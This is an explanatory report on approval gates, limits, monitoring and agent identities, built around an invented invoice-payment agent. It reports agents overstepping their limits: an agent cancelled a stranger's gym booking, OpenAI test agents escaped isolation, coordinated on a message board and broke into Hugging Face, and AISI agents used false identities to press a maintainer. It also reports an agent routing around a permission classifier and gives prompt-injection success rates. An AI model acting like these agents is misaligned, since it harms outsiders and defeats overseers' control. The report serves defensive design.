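| Pay under €5,000 to an account on file | Often only with the recipient's help | Lose up to €5,000 | Let it run, up to a total |
| Pay €5,000 or more | Often only with the recipient's help | Lose much more | Hold |
| Pay a new supplier | Often only with the recipient's help | Pay a fraudster | Hold |
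| Change a supplier's bank details | The entry, but not payments already made | Redirect all later payments | Hold |
| Email a supplier | No | Disclose prices or account numbers | Hold, except for standard queries |
| Delete a payment record | Perhaps, from a backup | Hide an error or a fraud | Forbid |
| Change its own limits | The setting, but not what followed | Disable the other safeguards | Forbid |

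A browser or a command line is hard to sort in this way because it allows almost anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking a coding agent to clear out old build files. The same command deletes only replaceable files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file that it reads. A gate that sorts actions by the text of the command can't distinguish these cases. The invoice agent is easier to control if it has separate tools for looking up orders and submitting payments, and no general-purpose tool.

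### An action nobody had classified

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, was experimenting with OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act as an agent, and wanted it to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that the agent found the gym's software let it book far earlier than the rules allowed. When Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether he could move up, the agent tested whether it could cancel another customer's reservation and removed the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent could not put the person back when Bird asked it to.

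Bird had described the episode earlier in 2026, but it became widely known when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported it on 10 August. The published details come largely from Bird and the agent's messages. Engadget notes that neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. A day after the broadcast, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case, stressing that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

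A designer listing this agent's actions would probably have written "book a class" and "cancel a class", thinking of the user's own bookings, and let the agent do both without approval. Cancelling a stranger's place is a separate action. It costs little money, but the agent cannot undo it and it harms an outsider, and either would have been a reason to require approval. Few people would think to list this action, because a booking system ought to refuse it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that this booking system had no safeguard against it.

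Since no list will be complete, the software should hold or refuse anything that isn't on it. That default only helps if the software can recognise what the agent is doing. If the agent can send any request to the gym's server, a gate that checks only whether a request is a cancellation will treat cancelling a stranger's booking the same as cancelling Bird's. A tool that cancels only bookings in Bird's name would have prevented the removal. Similarly, if a purchase order has no budget left, the invoice agent might cancel another department's order to free some, unless its tools confine it to the order in question.

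Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes messages in which an agent called a cancellation a test. A test on a live system still has an effect. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve other users or outside services.

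### Why the designer should fix the sorting beforehand

The gym agent in effect decided for itself that the removal needed no permission. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommend that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), also recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring prior approval for those with a high impact. Its examples of actions that need approval include system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

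An agent that decides when to ask for approval can be misled by the documents it reads. A forged invoice might state that the finance director has already approved the payment and no further check is necessary. A model could accept this as true, but the claim would not affect software that only compares the amount with 5,000 euros. A fixed rule is also easier to inspect. Safin and Balta point out that when a checkpoint always triggers at the same step, whatever the agent produces, an auditor can see where reviews take place.

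The agencies add likelihood to the usual criteria, but a low estimated likelihood of error is a poor reason to let an agent take an irreversible action without approval. A company has little basis for estimating how often a new agent will make a particular mistake, and an attacker can make a rare mistake likely, for example by sending forged invoices until the agent pays one.

A fixed list cannot anticipate every situation, and the agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to people. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can ask for approval when the list doesn't require it, but can never skip approval when the list does. The invoice company should also revise its list whenever it adds a tool or changes a connected system. In one of the guidance's fictional scenarios, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker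 later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

The guidance is stricter overall than this procedure might suggest, because it says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying out 800,000 euros a day is unlikely to count as one, so a company that followed the guidance closely would probably let the agent prepare payments and have people approve all of them.

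### What a 5,000-euro threshold misses

If the gate holds every invoice of 5,000 euros or more, a clerk reviews 40 invoices a day, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. These invoices make up 55 per cent of the money paid. The other 360 payments a day go out without review. In a month of 20 working days, that is 7,200 payments worth 7.2 million euros. As before, the table is based on the assumptions that 1 per cent of payments are wrong and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong payments she checks.

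| Invented figures, per day | 40 large invoices | 360 small invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review them all | 80 minutes | 12 hours |
| Wrong payments | 0.4, worth €4,400 | 3.6, worth €3,600 |
| Loss that review prevents | €2,200 | €1,800 |
| Loss prevented per hour of review | €1,650 | €150 |

An hour spent reviewing large invoices prevents eleven times as much loss as an hour spent on small ones, so it makes sense to start with the large ones. But reviewing small invoices still prevents 150 euros of loss an hour, which is more than many companies pay a clerk, so it could also be worthwhile. That depends on how much of a wrong payment the company could recover later. A regular supplier will usually credit a duplicate payment, but a fraudster will have moved the money. A company that sets its threshold only by how many invoices its clerks can handle may therefore be skipping checks that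 would save more than they cost.

The threshold also fails if someone splits an invoice. If a fraudster bills 12,000 euros as three invoices of 4,000, each is below the threshold, so the agent pays them all. An honest supplier who bills in instalments can cause the same problem, as can an employee who wants to avoid a review. The agent itself might split a payment after the gate holds it, since agents often try another way when something blocks them.

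A cumulative limit fixes this by counting earlier payments. In the version below, the gate adds up everything the agent has paid to the same bank account without approval in the past 30 days and holds any payment that would bring the total to 5,000 euros or more.

| Invoice (invented figures) | Threshold per payment | Limit per account over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| First €4,000 | Paid | Paid, total €4,000 |
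| Second €4,000 | Paid | Held, total would be €8,000 |
| Third €4,000 | Paid | Held, total would be €8,000 |

The fraudster still gets 4,000 euros, but the clerk sees the second invoice and has a reason to look back at the first. The limit should apply per bank account, because one fraudster can bill under several supplier names. It should also cover a rolling 30-day period. If the limit reset on the first of each month, someone could collect 4,000 euros on the last day of one month and again the next morning.

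A fraudster with ten bank accounts could still collect just under 50,000 euros. Holding the first payment to any new account makes this harder, and a daily limit on total unapproved payments caps the loss if it happens anyway. The agent normally pays 360,000 euros a day without approval, so a limit of 450,000 would leave some room for busy days. These limits create more work. A caterer who bills 1,500 euros a week would exceed the account limit with the fourth invoice, so the company might allow regular suppliers a higher total based on their usual billing.

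### Why bank details need approval at any amount

Changing a supplier's bank account moves no money, so a limit in euros doesn't apply to it, but the change determines where all later payments go. If a supplier sends four invoices a month averaging 11,000 euros, one false change could redirect 44,000 euros before the supplier complains. Restoring the old account number takes seconds but doesn't bring the money back. The designer should rate the change by what it makes possible, as well as by how easy it is to correct.

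A false change to a supplier's bank details also undermines the review of large payments. The clerk compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file, and after the change they match, so even a careful check won't reveal the fraud. The company has to catch it when the bank details change, even if the supplier's next invoice is for only 40 euros. The reviewer should call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the request arrived, because a forged email may include the fraudster's number.

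### Options between approval and none

For the small invoices, the company could use a weaker check than individual approval. Such checks differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Check | If nobody responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | The payment goes out | It needs someone to be watching |
| Approval of a plan | Nothing starts | The plan may be vague |
| Sampling afterwards | The payment has already gone out | It finds most errors too late or never |
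| Escalation by the agent | The doubtful payment waits | The agent may be wrong without being unsure |
| Approval by other agents | The payment waits for the agents | They may make the same mistake |

With a veto window, the gate delays a payment for a set time and then sends it unless someone objects. The company might list the day's small payments at two o'clock and release them at four. Until then, a payment is only a pending record, which Safin and Balta count as easy to undo, and the clerk can skim the list for duplicates. But a payment made at night would go out unseen unless the window runs only during working hours.

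Approving a plan works best when software can check each payment against it. A clerk could approve a list of suppliers and a maximum for each, and the gate would hold any payment outside those limits. A looser plan, such as "settle the furniture account", leaves the agent to decide which payments are covered.

Suppose a clerk checks a random 5 per cent of the small payments afterwards, or 18 a day, which takes 36 minutes. Of the 3.6 wrong payments a day, she would find one every five or six working days, even if she caught every error in her sample. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects many payments. If an update caused the agent to misread a tenth of the invoices, the day's sample would have about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of them. She could then stop the agent, although the first day's payments would already have gone out.

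Having the agent escalate works well for unusual cases, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar currency or two documents that contradict each other. Safin and Balta warn that overly frequent or vague requests wear down the user's trust. A convincing forgery is a bigger problem, because it gives the agent no reason to be unsure. The Five Eyes agencies note that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

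The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a person approve those with high stakes. They do not define moderate stakes or cite evidence of how well such approval works. They also warn that one compromised agent can mislead others by exploiting their trust and their procedures for reaching agreement. Checking agents can share the weaknesses of the agent they check, so they are more useful if they look at different evidence, such as the delivery record.

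### How well an AI model approves

Anthropic has published detailed results on using an AI model to approve an agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system whose fixed rules let read-only actions and edits to project files run without review. Most other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the material the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row,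 or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program stops.

The classifier runs a quick check on each action, then reasons at length about any it flags. On its own, the quick check missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set taken from real sessions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second step reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic had good reason to accept this, because programmers dislike interruptions. The invoice company might prefer to use only the quick check and send whatever it flags to a clerk. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, the clerk would have about 30 correct small payments to review each day, which would take an hour.

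Later tests produced very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people had similar ones. Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each case with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their result doesn't measure how well Anthropic's classifier works. In August, Anthropic also tested its classifier on the dangerous commands that the company had planted among the testers' prompts.

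| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Wu and colleagues, hidden harm | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 |
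| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |

The 17 per cent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with the 17 per cent, because they designed their requests to be hard. But as in the gym case, the agent in their test had to distinguish what belonged to its user from what belonged to strangers.

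In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code submission has not agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Clerks would often give the invoice agent equally vague instructions.

Ji and colleagues also found a gap in the fixed sorting. When the usual command to cancel a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file listing the jobs, and auto mode lets such edits run unchecked. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions in the test, and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. The invoice company would have the same gap if its gate held large payments but let the agent edit the payment file that the bank collects each evening. The designer should therefore sort actions by effect and check whether the agent can achieve the same effect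 another way.

In the planted-command test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the human testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have added little. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocks everything would score 100 per cent. The company also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to devise attacks on auto mode. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance to injections than of the approver's effectiveness.

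An approver does better when it can see what an action would do. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approving model what changed. With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm. It blocked 1.0 per cent of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent when the same model did not have that information. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this test, so Caper may do less well on other tests.

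Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what changed only after a command has run and lets it undo the changes. In a separate set of 682 tasks, 21.2 per cent ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7 per cent with no approval. They attribute the difference to leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can take back. The company can't take back a bank transfer either, or rehearse one in an isolated copy. But ordinary software can work out some of the effects beforehand, such as the supplier's new total for the month, and show them to the approver.

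Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. The invoice company would therefore keep a clerk for large payments and bank details and use a model, if at all, only for the 360 small payments. At the rates Anthropic measured in real sessions, the model would let through about 0.6 of the 3.6 wrong payments a day and block one or two correct ones. At the overall rates Ji and colleagues found, it would let through 2.9 wrong payments and block about 70 correct ones. None of these tests involved invoices, so the company would have to measure its own rates, for example by planting false invoices as it would to test a clerk.

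## Why full autonomy needs other safeguards in place of approval

If the invoice company removes its last approval gate, 400 payments a day will go out before any clerk sees them. The argument that other safeguards must replace the gate has five steps.

1. Approval does three jobs. It stops some bad payments, gives a person a regular chance to notice trouble, and puts a name to each decision.
2. A fully autonomous agent waits for nobody, so the company loses all three.
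3. The agent's own obedience can't reliably stop bad payments, because a model follows its instructions only most of the time and an attacker can exploit that.
4. People can't make up for the lost chance to notice trouble by reading everything the agent does, because it can act faster than they can read.
5. The company therefore needs ordinary software to enforce limits, continuous monitoring to notice trouble, and an identity that belongs to this agent alone, so that someone can answer for what it did.

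This can overstate how well approval worked, since most people in Anthropic's test approved the planted dangerous command. The replacement safeguards only have to protect the company better than its actual approval process did. A company that never measured how often its clerks caught problems doesn't know how much protection it is giving up.

Software limits can also miss errors that a clerk might catch. A limit can block a payment of 50,000 euros, or one to an unknown account, but it can't detect that a known supplier has billed 900 euros for chairs that never arrived unless someone has connected it to the delivery records. A careful clerk might phone the warehouse to check. If the company replaces approval with limits, it may accept more small errors in return for a known maximum loss.

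### How often hidden instructions succeed

An invoice might contain small print instructing the agent to pay a different bank account. Developers measure how often such attacks, called prompt injections, succeed and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Claude figures below come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an earlier VentureBeat article and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

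| Model and setting (2026) | What the test measured | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Any of 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Each attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Each attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
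| Claude Opus 5, general test | Any of 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | One attempt | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | Any of 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test | Average over hidden attacks | 3.77% |

On the general test, developed by the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic's rate fell from 5.5 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent with Opus 5, released about two months later. The setting can matter as much as the model. Attackers could usually hijack Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

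Results from one test don't carry over well to another. The two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own test, with rates of 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. They did much worse in Gray Swan's test, with rates of 30.4 and 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts. A company choosing among these models might therefore make opposite choices depending on which test it used.

The true success rate could still be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If it were 2.3 per cent, an attacker would still fail in all 129 about one time in 20. That calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of real attacks, but real attackers can look for weaknesses that the test missed.

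Attackers can also try again with little effort. The measured success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts is 20.0 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 3.1 per cent chance, the rate would be about 38 per cent. The gap suggests that success is concentrated in certain weak spots, and an attacker who finds one could probably use it repeatedly. If Gray Swan's rates apply to invoices, which nobody has shown, and 50 fraudsters each send the invoice agent 15 forged invoices, about one fraudster would succeed against Opus 5 and about ten against GPT-5.6 Sol.

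OpenAI's tests also distinguish hidden instructions from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the agent's rules. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time. The invoice agent is more exposed to hidden instructions, because strangers write much of what it reads. TechRepublic cautions that none of OpenAI's percentages is the probability of a breach in real use.

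Schneier, a security specialist, considers it impossible to prevent attacks in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December that it might never fully solve the problem. This evidence supports the claim that an agent will probably, but not certainly, obey its instructions, even though the best models now resist most attacks. For a company that pays 800,000 euros a day, the size of the loss from a successful attack matters as much as how often attacks succeed.

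### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can also break its limits when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, the company left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were fully autonomous because nobody approved their individual actions. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and usually from each other.

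Some tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They gained access to the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

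OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They assumed it would check whether they had obtained the answer honestly, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

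Several agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but continued. One paused over this, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and at least one acted to stop the transfer of private data. The models showed some restraint, but not consistently enough for it to be the only safeguard.

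The isolation was meant to be that barrier, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a software service they were allowed to use. Ordinary software gives the same decision for the same request, but its rules can still contain mistakes. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. The invoice company, for example, could set a daily limit at the bank as well as in its own payment software.

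The agents had also shared one credential for the software service. When many agents use the same account, the service's records alone may not show which agent did what, and cancelling the credential cuts off all of them. After a break-in, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in early July, but the later attack still happened. Separate identities help people trace an agent and shut it off, but they don't prevent it from taking harmful actions.

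### Could people have kept up?

The agents wrote 70,000 messages in about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 194 hours, or 24 working days. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

The invoice agent is slow enough for two clerks to check all of its payments. But its pace depends on the flow of work, and a fault could speed it up. At one payment a second, the agent would send all 400 in under seven minutes, and a manager who checked every half hour would probably find out afterwards. Without an approval gate to hold payments in a queue, the company needs a limit on how fast the agent can pay, or monitoring that can stop it within seconds.

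Speed was only part of the problem at OpenAI, because people had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July after an outage, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

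OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. At the time, it ran such monitors on many other systems, but not on these tests.

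OpenAI has since introduced a rule for the most severe alerts. If the people on duty cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At its normal pace, the invoice agent would make 25 payments in that time, together worth 50,000 euros on average. The company might do better to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards, since a supplier can usually wait half an hour to be paid.

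### The UK institute's 122 test runs

Later in July, a similar problem occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but AISI found that in ten runs they took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

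| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure had been narrow and the outcome had depended on people's vigilance.

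AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. The set-up had no finer limit on what the agents could do online and no monitoring designed for the test. General security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

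Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it warns against estimating how often such misbehavior would happen elsewhere.

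The maintainer's refusal is also evidence in favour of approval, because the agent couldn't change the project without a person's consent. AISI had no equivalent approval step of its own, so it depended on a stranger to stop the change. If an agent sends a fraudulent bank transfer, there is usually no outsider to refuse it, because the recipient has every reason to accept the money.

| What approval might have provided | Gap at OpenAI | Gap at AISI |
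|---|---|---|
| Stopping bad actions | Isolation had unknown flaws, and product safeguards were off | Internet access was open, without fine-grained limits |
| Noticing trouble | Reasoning monitors did not cover the tests, and an early alert did not stop them | Monitoring was general and caught the problem late |
| Showing who acted | Many agents shared a credential | Agents invented identities and reused accounts left by others |

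The last gap at AISI shows that identity depends on the other safeguards. A company can give its invoice agent its own account, but if the agent can browse freely, it might open another account elsewhere. The company's records would then show only part of what the agent did.

### Failures in ordinary work

In both incidents, agents were instructed to attack something in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that its production set-up for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. An office agent is therefore unlikely to behave like the ones in July, although the first episode in OpenAI's account began with a spreadsheet.

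On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to get online through a software service, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. An invoice agent told to clear every invoice by evening could face the same difficulty when a purchase order is missing, and might look for another way to get the payment through.

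OpenAI responded partly by changing its training. It is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause, but OpenAI also increased isolation and now requires monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Ordinary users have similar trouble outside these test conditions, as when the gym agent cancelled a stranger's booking.

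The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes a fictional company that gives an agent wide access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs because its permissions allow it. A person approving each action might have questioned the deletion. Without that approval, the company needs to limit the agent's permissions to installing updates and keep a copy of the logs that the agent can't change.

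### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They also note concerns that harm from autonomous AI is harder to anticipate and that responsibility for an AI's actions is harder to trace. These concerns are most serious for an agent with a general-purpose computer and open internet access, because nobody can list everything it might do or say how much harm it could cause at worst. The July incidents support the objection to full autonomy for such agents.

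If an agent has a single payment tool, a fixed list of accounts and a daily limit, the company can work out the most it could lose in a day and decide whether it could bear that loss. That calculation depends on the limits holding, and at OpenAI one important barrier failed. But an agent that pays invoices can do its work without tools for exploring the company's network, and the bank can enforce its own limit. If the company can't put a credible upper limit on the damage, it should keep the approval gate.

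Responsibility is harder to settle with technology. The Five Eyes agencies describe several agents that together wrongly approve a payment, leaving records so scattered that nobody can find the cause. Giving each agent its own identity would at least connect each step to one agent. It would not settle who has to answer to the supplier or repay the money, so the company also has to name a person responsible for the agent. Because that person hasn't seen each payment, they should answer for the limits and the monitoring, not for missing a particular forged invoice.

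### Would low-risk tasks be safe enough?

A company that followed the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks could still run a fully autonomous invoice agent if it made the task small enough. For example, it might let the agent pay only regular suppliers, up to 200 euros per invoice and 2,000 euros a day. If the limits held, even a completely compromised agent could cost the company at most 2,000 euros in payments before the next morning.

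This task is low-risk because of the limits. The spreadsheet task also looked harmless, but the agent had access to a service it could try to misuse. The agencies recognise the problem and recommend controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities. Their advice limits where companies should use autonomous agents, but companies still need safeguards there.

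Good monitoring would not make the invoice agent's full workload low-risk either. The agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest expanding an agent's autonomy gradually, which would let the company start with small payments and see how well the limits on the agent work.

### Will better models make outside limits unnecessary?

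The fall in prompt-injection rates partly supports this objection. If models become reliable enough, a limit may rarely stop a bad payment and mostly delay good ones. Better model behaviour also protects against harms that limits can't prevent, since software can't anticipate every harmful use of a permitted tool. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

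OpenAI added stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity, including its reasoning, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It did so even though it describes the model as significantly harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says the model can find unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

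A better model may not reduce a company's losses if the company also loosens the agent's limits. The expected loss is the number of chances to fail multiplied by the probability of failure and the average cost of a failure. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often, and the invoice company then lets the agent make payments ten times as large. The expected loss stays the same, but the worst single loss is ten times greater. The expected loss falls only if the company increases the payments by less than a factor of ten.

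A reliable model also can't correct instructions that are wrong. If the finance department enters a false account number in the supplier file, an obedient agent will send money to that account. A limit on payments to recently changed accounts would catch the error however reliable the model is. The case for outside limits would weaken if tests showed very low failure rates over long periods of real payment work, including under determined attack, but the published tests are much narrower.

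### Backing up approval or replacing it

The three safeguards are useful at every level of autonomy. Even a supervised agent can misuse a broad credential, and a clerk who approves its payments can miss a forged account number. But a safeguard has a different role when a person still approves each action. Suppose there are again four wrong payments a day, the clerk catches half of those she sees, and the software limits independently catch half of those they check.

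| Wrong payments that go out per day (invented figures) | Limits work | Limits fail |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every payment | 1, worth €2,000 | 2, worth €4,000 |
| Nobody approves payments | 2, worth €4,000 | 4, worth €8,000 |

If the limits fail, it costs the company an extra 2,000 euros a day with a clerk in place and an extra 4,000 without one. The 4,000 covers only ordinary errors. If the limits fail on a day when someone has hijacked the agent, all the money the agent can reach is at risk.

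Safeguards that replace approval therefore have to meet a higher standard. Limits need to cover only the most dangerous payments if a clerk checks the rest, but a fully autonomous agent needs limits that cover every action with an effect and block any action that isn't explicitly allowed. Weekly checks of the records may be enough to back up a clerk, but monitoring that replaces her has to run whenever the agent does, and a person or an automated system has to be able to stop the agent at any hour.

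Giving an agent its own account also matters more once nobody approves its payments. Sharing an account with another program is poor practice even for a supervised agent, but the approval record still shows which clerk released each payment. Without approvals, the agent's account may be the only link between a payment and anyone responsible for it.

A semi-autonomous agent needs safeguards that back up human approval and safeguards that replace it. The company's limits back up the clerk on the 40 large invoices and replace her on the 360 small ones. An assessor can tell which role a safeguard plays by working out what would happen to a wrong payment if it failed. The safeguard is a backup if a clerk would still have to release the payment, and a replacement if the money would leave the bank. The company should test a replacement as thoroughly as any other control that is its only protection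 against losing money to an error.

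## Giving an agent its own identity and credentials

The account used for a payment can identify the invoice agent only if nobody else uses that account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly let agents log in as them. The post draws on public comments and discussions with industry and gives no figures, so it doesn't establish how widespread the practice is.

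### Three ways for an agent to log in

A company can let an agent borrow a person's login or share a service account (an account for programs) with other software. It can also give the agent a dedicated identity, with an account and credentials that belong to that agent alone.

| Arrangement (invented company) | What the log shows | What the company can revoke | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
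| Agent borrows a clerk's login | The clerk made the payment | The clerk's own access | Everything the clerk can do |
| Agent shares a service account | "Finance automation" made the payment | Access for every program on the account | The combined rights of those programs |
| Agent has a dedicated identity | The invoice agent made the payment | The agent's access alone | The agent's rights, until the credential expires or the company cancels it |

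If the agent works under the clerk's account, it may be able to defeat the approval gate by proposing a payment and then approving it, and the log will show that she did both. Approval on a separate device can prevent this, but neither the clerk nor the company can prove whether she or the agent proposed a disputed payment. An agent can use a person's account even if nobody shares a password. NIST describes agents that run on an employee's own computer under the employee's account, with access to whatever the employee can open.

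Suppose instead that the invoice agent shares a service account with a payroll export and a nightly sales report. A thief who finds the report's key can send payments, even though the report only needed to read totals. Staff may hesitate to cancel the key because that would also stop payroll. Shared keys tend to last a long time and sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is calling, because it works for anyone who has a copy.

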